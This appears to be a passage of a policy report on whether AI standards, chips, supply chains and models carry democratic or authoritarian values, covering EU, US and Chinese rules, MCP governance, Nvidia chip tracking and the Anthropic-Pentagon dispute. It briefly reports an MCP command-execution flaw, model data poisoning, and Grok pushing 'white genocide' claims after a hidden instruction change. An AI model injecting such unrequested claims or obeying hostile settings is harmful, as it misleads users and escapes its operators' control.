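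Nobody needs the standards yet, because the EU has postponed the duties they explain. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and others until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

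Once the duties apply, they will bind any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, including Chinese and American companies. That gives the European texts more legal reach abroad than the Chinese standard, although they contain much less political content.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States has no general AI law to attach such standards to, so it has used federal buying power instead. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, only if the model follows two principles. It must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral, which means its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

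The order's examples of bias all come from one side of American politics. It names "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and lists critical race theory and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to. Someone who thinks systemic racism exists would call a model biased if it were trained to cast doubt on the idea, and would have as much right to call the order a political standard as Trump had to call the models woke.

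The White House budget office turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Agencies had until March 2026 to put the principles into their buying rules, and new contracts must make compliance a condition of payment. Agencies mostly ask for paperwork, such as the company's rules of use, a description of the model and a way for officials to report bad answers, and there is no list of test questions or pass mark. The order lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give a model, and it allows exceptions for national security.

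As written, this is much milder than the Chinese system, and it governs the answers federal employees get from models. The public can still use any chatbot. But a company that trains one model for everybody might adjust it for its largest customer, and the public would then get the adjusted version too. The budget office would not need to order that change, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

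The White House published an AI Action Plan in the same month as the order. It told the government to use its position in international standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main American guide to AI risk, a voluntary document that the previous administration had published in 2023. The values in a voluntary text can evidently change with an election, and companies abroad that had copied the guide would have to decide which version's values to follow.

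Drawing on earlier American attempts to enforce values through technology, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) warn in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that governments and companies can use technology to disguise their aims, because the public stops noticing a choice once it has become a technical detail. They recommend designs that keep options open where possible. The article isn't a neutral account, since Mulligan had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and it presents that administration's initiatives as good examples. But the warning applies equally to Democratic and Republican rules.

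### A standard that leaves the values blank

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard to have spread across political systems. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI. Senior managers write an AI policy and set objectives, staff assess the risks and the effects on people, and auditors check whether everyone follows the policy. An appendix lists 38 controls, such as keeping records and telling users about a system's limits. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

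The organisation sets the objectives. A children's hospital could be certified, and so could a company that helps secret police find dissidents, provided it assessed its risks and kept its records in order. Assessing the effects on people might make some managers reconsider, but the standard does not prohibit any particular effect.

The EU's committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard deals mainly with risks as the organisation sees them, while the AI Act protects the people on whom the system is used. This is one reason Europe wrote EN 18286. The case shows Solow-Niederman's dilemma in practice. The international standard was acceptable nearly everywhere because it left the contested choices open, so it could not be used to implement a law that had already made them.

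### What it means to lead 78 standards

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance, security and how people interact with computers, and 49 for particular uses, including factories, logistics, water supply and "smart cities". The article does not list the standards' titles.

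Leading a project usually means proposing it and supplying its editor. Editors have real influence because they set the scope, write the first draft and decide how to deal with comments. But the participating countries must vote to approve an ISO or IEC project before it can start, and again before publication. A clause about socialist core values would have to survive votes that include Germany, Japan and the United States. The number of projects a country leads is therefore as poor a guide to its political influence as the number of 5G patents it holds.

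One example from the regulator shows the limit. China and several other countries have drafted an international guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China's domestic standard also covers. The regulator mentioned deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data, risks that worry governments of every kind, whereas its domestic standard begins with subversion of state power.

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, argues in *The tech standards that shape the future* that standards for products people use directly tend to have the most direct normative influence, so some of the 49 application standards deserve a closer look. A smart city standard could include police functions, as the ITU's facial recognition drafts did, or it could cover the format of traffic data. Each standard has to be read to see whether it contains political values.

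Researchers disagree about what China wants from AI standards. In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025) analysed its policy documents on the subject and found mainly an economic strategy. Chinese policymakers repeat a saying that first-tier companies set standards, second-tier ones develop technology and third-tier ones sell products, and they want to be in the first tier. On this account, standards help spread Chinese technology abroad. As American and European markets have closed, Beijing has relied more on companies, open-source models and poorer countries. Clingendael quotes a similar industry saying, "whoever owns the standard, owns the market".

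*Geopolitics* (2025), by contrast, argues that Beijing uses AI as an ideological tool to promote centralised control as an alternative to liberal democracy. Its evidence comes from two national strategies, Made in China 2025 and the AI development plan of 2017. These plans are good evidence of what the Communist Party hopes for, but they don't show that any value reached an international standard.

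An older dispute suggests that the two motives can coexist and that neither guarantees success. In 2003 China announced that every wireless device sold there must use its own security protocol, WAPI, instead of Wi-Fi's. Officials feared that foreigners could spy through the American-led standard. Zhu and colleagues cite the view that Wi-Fi gives users more freedom and anonymity, while WAPI gives the state more control. Foreign companies and the US government called the rule a trade barrier, and China backed down. Wi-Fi became normal in China too, but WAPI remained compulsory in places such as government departments. In 2006 ISO and IEC members voted against making WAPI an international standard.

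The evidence better supports the market explanation for the international standards. China's political preferences are much easier to find in the rules it writes for its own companies, on which foreign delegations have no vote.

### The protocols that AI agents use

Some of the standards that could matter most for surveillance come from American companies rather than from these bodies. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to do things such as read a person's email, search a database or book a train. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents one message format for all such tools. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) counts more than 170,000 tools that support it. About 15 months after its release in November 2024, MCP had over 70,000 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number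 of connected computers.

Anthropic gave the protocol to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation's charter limits its top rank of membership to eight companies, and American companies hold all eight places: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, while all the members of the next rank share a single seat. Two "lead maintainers", who hold the post for life, make the final decisions on the protocol itself. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter until late 2028.

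The IETF fills its senior posts very differently. A committee of ten people, drawn at random from regular participants, chooses the leaders, and another random committee can remove them, so ordinary participants have some way to get rid of a bad leader. Companies still have a great deal of influence there, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft documents in the 2010s. Bucknall and colleagues found no way for ordinary participants to remove leaders at the foundation or in MCP, though they don't claim that anyone has abused the power. Concentrating power this way may also help a young protocol move quickly.

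No government designed MCP. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu adopted it in 2025, and this did not make them more democratic. Its effect on a state's power over people will depend on choices that its maintainers have only partly made or have left to others.

One political choice in AI standards is how an agent identifies itself. It can give a tool a temporary name, a company's name or a permanent identifier tied to a person. Suppose a journalist's agent searches court records, messages a source and buys a train ticket. If each request carried the journalist's permanent identifier, any police force that could compel the tools' operators to hand over their records could reconstruct the investigation. Temporary identifiers would make this much harder. The US standards agency, NIST, has supported a paper on agent identity, and the ITU and China's CAICT, one of the backers of New IP,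 have begun work on agent standards.

Logging is harder to judge because a record of an agent's actions can help both the police and those who oversee them. If a police department used an agent to search its files, a log would let a judge see what it had searched for, but a log of the journalist's agent would be just as useful to the police. A protocol could reduce the conflict by keeping a private user's log on their own machine and a public body's log where an outsider can inspect it.

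MCP's specification requires that users consent to every use of their data and keep control of what they share, but it leaves the makers of each application to implement this. The specification added a proper way to authorise access in March 2025, as an optional feature, and many developers implemented it incorrectly. In one study of servers that used it, 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered the programs that connect to them. In November 2025 the maintainers introduced a better registration method, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing programs would still work.

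In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that an attacker who could alter an application's settings could make it run any command through MCP. One proposed fix was to let applications launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that application makers were responsible for guarding their own settings, and the change would have broken every existing server of that type. The fix would have made agents safer, but it would also have required someone to keep the list of verified servers, and a government could order whoever kept the list to remove a tool for evading censorship.

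Companies have both resisted and complied with such pressure. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would let it read their encrypted web traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting around Chinese censorship from its Chinese app store because Chinese law required it.

Bucknall and colleagues use the internet's history to show how hard it is to add a protection later. The early internet connected academics who trusted each other, so its designers left encryption out. The web's basic protocol became a standard in 1996 without it, and an encrypted version followed in 2000. Yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still sent pages unencrypted by default. The technology worked, but website owners had to pay for certificates and found them difficult to install. Free certificates,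 browser warnings and an order from the US government to its own agencies changed the default.

The comparison covers security and governance, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out geopolitics. It is also imperfect, because public money funded the early internet, whereas commercial companies produced agent protocols within months. Developers also update AI models so often that some weaknesses may disappear with a better model. But people adopt MCP, as they did the internet, because others already use it, and every new server makes a default harder to change.

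### Which of these values are embedded?

The Chinese standard easily passes the first test, because a model that meets its pass marks helps the state to silence criticism. Inside China it also passes the second, since a company that switched off the required behaviour could lose its filing. The behaviour is hard to remove for the same reason, although the difficulty comes from the regulation and not from the design. The fourth test is harder to pass, because Chinese law banned the same content before the standard existed, and Baidu's chatbot was already avoiding questions about Tiananmen in March 2023. Researchers have measured how Chinese models treat political questions, but their results can't separate the effect of the standard from that of the law and the companies' own caution.

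The American purchasing rule favours an outcome that is political in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't clearly change the state's power to watch or punish anybody, so it fails the first test under the narrow definition. ISO/IEC 42001 also fails this test. The test can't be applied to the 78 standards as a group.

MCP passes the third test because it would be very hard to replace. An agent that stopped using it would lose access to most of its tools, and the companies most able to back a rival already belong to the foundation. It doesn't yet pass the first test, because its rules on identity, logging and permission don't consistently favour the state or the citizen. If it began to require permanent identifiers, it would pass at once, and the requirement would apply to tens of thousands of servers.

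The European logging rules for face recognition pass the first test, but the others can't be applied until the duties take effect. The clearest evidence may then come from outside the EU. A company that has built the logs into its product for European police might sell the same version to police in a country whose law doesn't require them. If those officers leave the logs running, and courts or journalists there find abuses they would otherwise have missed, the design will have had an effect without a law requiring it.

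## Do chips and suppliers pass on values, or only power?

Anyone can read a published standard and build to it, but a chip or a cloud account comes from one company, which answers to one government and often keeps some control after the sale. Politicians who call a supply chain "democratic" are usually describing the supplier's home country. Whether the customer gets anything democratic with the product depends on what the product does and what control the supplier keeps over it.

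### What a processor favours

An AI chip mostly multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the results. A program that deletes forbidden posts and one that translates newspaper articles can have the same architecture and differ only in the examples they learned from, so the chip does the same kind of arithmetic for both.

Open-weight models make it easy to check whether chips pass on values. DeepSeek's models run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and they give the same answers on either, apart from small rounding differences. A user who moved from American to Chinese hardware might notice a change in speed, but the model would answer or refuse questions about Xi Jinping just as it did before.

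American chips have also been used directly for repression. In 2020 the New York Times reported that Chinese police analysed surveillance of the Uyghur minority at a computing centre in Urumqi that ran on Intel and Nvidia processors.

A few chip features lean towards particular political values. Nvidia's data-centre chips include circuits for decoding video, which would help police search thousands of camera feeds but would be just as useful to a film archive. The newer chips also offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip works on it, so that a cloud company can't read its customers' data or pass it to the police. This is probably the closest an AI chip comes to having a democratic value built in. But the operator has to turn it on, and it would protect the files of secret police as well as those of journalists.

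Engineers can build a political value into a chip, as they did with the US government's Clipper Chip in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but two government agencies each held part of every chip's key so police with legal authority could listen. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that identified the key, keeping the encryption while locking out the police. Hardly any private customers bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

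### Location checks and the H20

The US Congress is considering a less intrusive feature for AI chips. The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require that, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, exported AI chips have a way of verifying their location. It would also make the Commerce Department study ways to confirm what a chip is computing ("workload verification") and to change how illegally obtained chips work.

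Timing a signal is one way to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip licensed for Singapore but sitting in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Smugglers can't speed the signal up, so they would have to copy the chip's key and have another machine in Singapore reply in its place.

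The method is fairly crude. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rented a chip in Singapore over the internet would pass the check.

China's government reacted to the proposal long before Congress had voted on it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws and asked for documents about "backdoor security risks", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). As evidence, it said American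 AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It also cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking, according to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The regulator didn't publish any technical finding about the H20.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). The company went further in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which used the Clipper Chip as a warning and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The post accepted optional software that the user controlled.

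Nvidia's denial is probably true, because a hidden switch would ruin its sales everywhere if anyone found it. But customers can't confirm it themselves, since they can't see all of a chip's circuits or built-in software. Users of the NSA's random number generator had a similar problem.

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed since then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that when Nvidia first described its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, customers could choose whether to use it. TechRound reported that Nvidia said it could not control any machine that ran the software. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives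 had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they were outside the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A neocloud that must run the software to buy chips no longer controls it in the sense that Nvidia meant in its blog post.

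Besides location, the tool records how busy each chip is, its power use, its temperature and its faults, according to Converge Digest, which says it can also verify that nobody has tampered with the chip's built-in software. Nvidia has published the code that gathers the data, so customers can see what data it sends out. None of this reveals the text that a model reads or writes, although several weeks of heavy use might suggest that someone was training a large model.

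### What Congress may pass

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the bill by 42 votes to none in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed a less strict version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits or regular declarations by a trusted company in place of signal timing. It omits the studies of workload verification and of ways to alter illegally obtained chips.

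The June text also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches or "geofencing", which would stop a chip working outside an approved area. This does not ban the department from requiring either. The department could still study other ways to prevent unauthorised use and, after an assessment, require stronger mechanisms. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the record would cover only chips abroad, including those that American companies run there.

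Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that three chip measures might go into the defence bill. They are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

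The AI Overwatch Act would also cover Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department already has rules on this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes such restrictions as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how people use computing power over time. These restrictions are likely to require more monitoring than an ordinary export ban, which customs officers can enforce at ports, because a cloud company must identify all its customers before it can exclude some of them.

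### What each supplier can do after delivery

Suppose the city with the parking chatbot is in a country whose government has just fallen out with Washington. The city uses American technology throughout, and a White House official asks its suppliers to pressure the city. How much each supplier could do depends on where its product runs.

| Supplier | What it can stop | What it can see | What it can change |
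|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of chips in the city's own server room | New chips, repairs and software updates; the installed chips keep working | Nothing by default; with a tracking tool, their location and how busy they are | Only what the city installs as an update |
| Cloud provider | The whole service, within minutes | Account details, traffic and any stored records that the city hasn't locked with its own keys | Prices, terms and the equipment on offer |
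| Company that serves a model over the internet | Every answer | Every question and every answer | The model itself, including what it refuses to discuss |
| Developer of an open-weight model that the city has downloaded | Only future versions | Nothing | Nothing |

A ban on chip sales would hurt the city slowly, as its equipment aged. The cloud provider could take the chatbot offline the same day. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court could also order the provider to hand over records, even those stored abroad. The company that serves the model could leave the chatbot running but change its answers. If an engineer made it stop explaining how to register a protest, the city might not find out for weeks.

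Suppliers have already used some of these powers. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner, after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. That September Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated.

Suppliers can also use leverage to enforce a value. The same month, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The cutoff limited a state's power to watch people, but that limit came from the contract and Microsoft's ability to close an account, not from the software, which had stored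 the recordings without difficulty. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

A supplier that uses its leverage can also weaken it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the American decision to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, did not seem to have changed China's drive to build its own chips. A country whose supply has been cut off, or that has heard foreign politicians propose cutting it off, has good reason to look for another supplier even if the product is excellent.

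### Why governments banned Huawei's equipment

Replacing a supplier would not remove authoritarian values from a 5G network if the standard itself carried them. Several democracies have barred Huawei from their 5G networks, and people often describe these bans as a defence of democratic technology. But Ericsson and Nokia, which replaced Huawei in many of these networks, build to the same 3GPP standard. A British phone that connects to an Ericsson mast still uses polar codes, which Huawei promoted, and the network has the same police interception functions.

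These governments worried about the supplier's continuing access. A phone company depends on the maker of its network equipment for software updates, and the maker's engineers often help run the network. Australia cited this access when it excluded such suppliers in August 2018, saying that some were likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Huawei could hardly refuse a secret order and then win in an independent court. This difference between political systems lies in the law that governs the supplier, not in the design of the equipment.

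The British government ran a Huawei-funded centre where specialists looked for weaknesses in the company's software. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects, but British security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused them. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network.

Britain reversed this decision in July, after Washington barred chip makers that used American technology from producing Huawei's designs. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in equipment built with substitute chips. They told operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, which ministers estimated would cost up to £2 billion. American power over chip makers therefore did much to end Huawei's leverage over British networks, without anyone having to find a hidden function in the chips or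 the network equipment.

Governments can reasonably ban a supplier on these grounds without waiting for proof of a backdoor, because the danger is what the supplier might do later. But the same reasoning applies to American suppliers. A Brazilian or Indian official who reads about the Nayara case could conclude that depending on Microsoft is also a security risk, though American companies can at least challenge their government in open court.

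### Democratic alliances and their conditions

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose a bundle of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications for a particular country, and the government may help with financing and diplomacy. According to the order, the United States should make sure other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models.

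The order's conditions are mainly about security. Each group must comply with American export controls, investment rules and policies on end users. The order does not require a buyer to hold elections, let judges review police surveillance or keep the system away from its secret police. A ministry could meet every condition in the order and still use the package to search its critics' messages, unless an export official or one of the suppliers objected.

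Export officials have some power to object to sales on human rights grounds. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to several Chinese surveillance companies because of their part in the repression of the Uyghurs, and since 2020 it has considered human rights when reviewing nearly all export licence applications. In 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments endorsed a voluntary code on using export controls to prevent serious human rights abuses. These measures come closer to a democratic condition on use than anything in the export programme's founding order, but officials decide case by case, and their decisions can change under a new administration.

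The State Department launched the Pax Silica grouping in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of chips and critical minerals among friendly countries. According to the Atlantic Council, the grouping presents this coordination as crucial to competitiveness in AI. Its founding signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy, joined in January 2026. The members promise each other reliable supplies and protection from countries of concern, but these promises do not oblige any government to treat its own citizens differently.

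In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements guard against the chips or their computing power reaching China, but do little to protect Emirati dissidents.

### A supplier's values as a security risk

The clearest attempt by a supplier to attach democratic conditions to AI took place inside the United States, between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude in its contracts, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department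 to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later an official ordered its removal within 180 days. The law behind the decision, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows agencies to exclude suppliers whose products could threaten security. Congress passed it while Washington was trying to remove Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky from government systems.

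The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review what it does, but neither can easily control a company's list of forbidden uses. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation because its maker disapproves. Amodei replied in February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. On that view, a standard of "lawful" use would leave a great deal of surveillance unchecked.

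The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The court was therefore worried about much the same kind of leverage that the Australians had feared from Huawei.

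A federal court in California had reached a very different result in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but one treats the dispute as a matter of security judgement and the other as punishment.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also reports Anthropic's argument that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree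 to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

The prohibition on mass surveillance counts as a democratic value even in the narrow sense, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how easily a determined buyer can refuse such a value. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal.

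### Planners who asked where the data came from

Most buyers have far less power over their suppliers than the Pentagon does. Ben Gansky of Arizona State University used a freedom of information request to get three years of emails between a public planning consortium and the company that sold it an AI tool. His paper *The Politics of AI Systems Are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains* (2025) follows transit planners in Oregon who insisted that the company and its technology be transparent and accountable.

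The argument gradually turned to training data. The planners reasonably wanted to know where it came from. If a tool learned travel patterns from phone records, for example, residents might want to know whether anyone had agreed to that and whether the data missed people without smartphones. Trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements limited what the planners could find out. The supply chain added to the problem because models and datasets are built from other models and datasets, so even a cooperative vendor may be unable to describe all the data its suppliers used.

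Gansky concludes that there are fundamental limits on how ethical, or how well suited to their setting, tools that depend on such supply chains can be. We can't tell from one case how common the problem is, and a larger customer might have got more answers. But the obstacles he names are ordinary features of commercial contracts and would turn up in many other cities. Some American local governments now ask vendors to fill in a standard fact sheet about each AI product, which can include only what the vendor knows and is willing to say. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied this form in *Disclosure or Marketing?* because there was little evidence about how people write or use such documents.

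The Oregon planners had democratic values and the legal authority to choose a supplier, but the system they used reflected decisions that other companies had made earlier and kept secret. In that sense, supply chains limit how far the people at the end of them can act on their values. The limit does not favour any particular political system, since a police state that bought the same product would know just as little about the product's data.

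### Who holds the bottlenecks

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (2025), by James Muldoon, Ana Valdivia and Adam Badger, gives a wider account of this secrecy. It follows ChatGPT through four stages: infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste. It starts with mining, much earlier than most accounts do. Nvidia's report on minerals from conflict areas lists 259 companies that supplied the tantalum, tin and gold in its chips. The preparation stage includes low-paid workers who label training data, and their employers often prefer not to say which AI company the work is for.

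Further along the supply chain, a few companies dominate. Muldoon and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market for the best AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. Most of the leverage in this field comes from these bottlenecks. The MATCH Act works only because ASML has no equal, and Nvidia can make neoclouds accept a tracking tool because they have few good alternatives.

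Muldoon and colleagues use "politics" to mean the struggles that begin when someone challenges an arrangement that had seemed natural. Their examples include Chileans who oppose new data centres and lithium mines over their water use, and data workers who organise for better conditions. They argue that bottlenecks also give regulators and protesters a place to apply pressure. Their examples are a fair reminder that "democratic" supply chains can depend on people who had no say in them. This complaint differs from the claim that a chip spreads democracy or dictatorship to its buyer, and it applies to Chinese and American companies alike, although their suppliers and workers would differ.

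### Hardware and contracts under the four tests

A general-purpose chip fails the first test because its design doesn't favour either kind of state. It also fails the fourth, because the same open-weight model gives the same answers on American and Chinese chips.

A remote kill switch would pass the first test. A government that could shut down a foreign newspaper's data centre could silence people who had no vote in its elections and perhaps no standing in its courts. The switch would be authoritarian in the narrow sense even if the government were a democracy. It would also pass the next two tests, because customers could not turn it off and could remove it only by replacing the chips. But nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia's chips have such a switch, so there are no outcomes to compare.

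Location checks are a much weaker case of chips passing on values. A register of AI chips extends the American government's surveillance, but mainly of companies and buildings. Neoclouds will have to run the tool or lose their supply of chips. That pressure comes almost entirely from Nvidia's market position, since an engineer could uninstall the software in an afternoon. The checks would be a stronger case if they reported what each chip was computing and for whom, which the study of workload verification in the original Senate bill might have led them to do.

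Huawei's 5G equipment fails the first test unless somebody can name a feature that favours the Chinese state. The governments that banned it generally did not try to, because their case rested on leverage.

Anthropic's limits openly favoured a political outcome, but they were clauses in a contract. Such clauses can bind a customer who needs the product more than the supplier needs the sale. The Pentagon could use other suppliers, and it gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

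## Do AI models repeat the politics of the country that made them?

DeepSeek's models give the same answers on American and Chinese chips, so any politics in those answers must come from the model or the software around it. Researchers have tested dozens of models on political questions since 2023 and found that Chinese models withhold far more information about Chinese politics than other models do. American and European models also have slants, and some of the American models' slant probably comes from Chinese state media.

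### Four routes into a chatbot

A developer builds a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer gives it examples of good answers, has people or other models choose between pairs of its answers, and adjusts it to produce more of the kind they chose. Both stages change the model's trained parameters, called weights, and anyone who copies the model copies these too. The company that runs a chatbot can also surround the model with software that is not part of the weights.

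| Route | Example | In the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Party news articles that other websites have copied | Yes |
| What raters reward | Raters who prefer a polite refusal to a frank answer | Yes |
| Rules the maker must follow | China's requirement to uphold "core socialist values" | Only if the maker complies by changing the training |
| Software around the model | Hidden instructions, keyword filters, deleted conversations | No |

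Gaps in training text can slant a model, as can the text itself. Chinese censors have spent decades deleting posts about protests, so a model trained on the Chinese web will have little text about them to learn from. A model can also learn from text produced in another country. DeepSeek told the journal *Nature* that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

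Raters can shift a model's opinions without meaning to. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human ratings moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and affluent people (cited in Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, *Artificial Authority*, 2025).

A law affects a model only through what the company does to obey it. By November 2025, 611 Chinese services had completed the compulsory filing with the internet regulator, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The regulator also ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI between April and July 2025. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes the regulator's report that the company Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that another, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Baichuan's change would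 affect the weights of its later models, whereas 360 changed a filter.

Baidu's Ernie Bot filtered some prompts crudely, suggesting a new topic and then erasing the conversation. In the United States, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

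Anyone can check whether an open-weight model's refusals come from its weights or from the surrounding software by running the model on their own machine. If it still refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, the refusal comes from the weights.

### What Chinese models leave out

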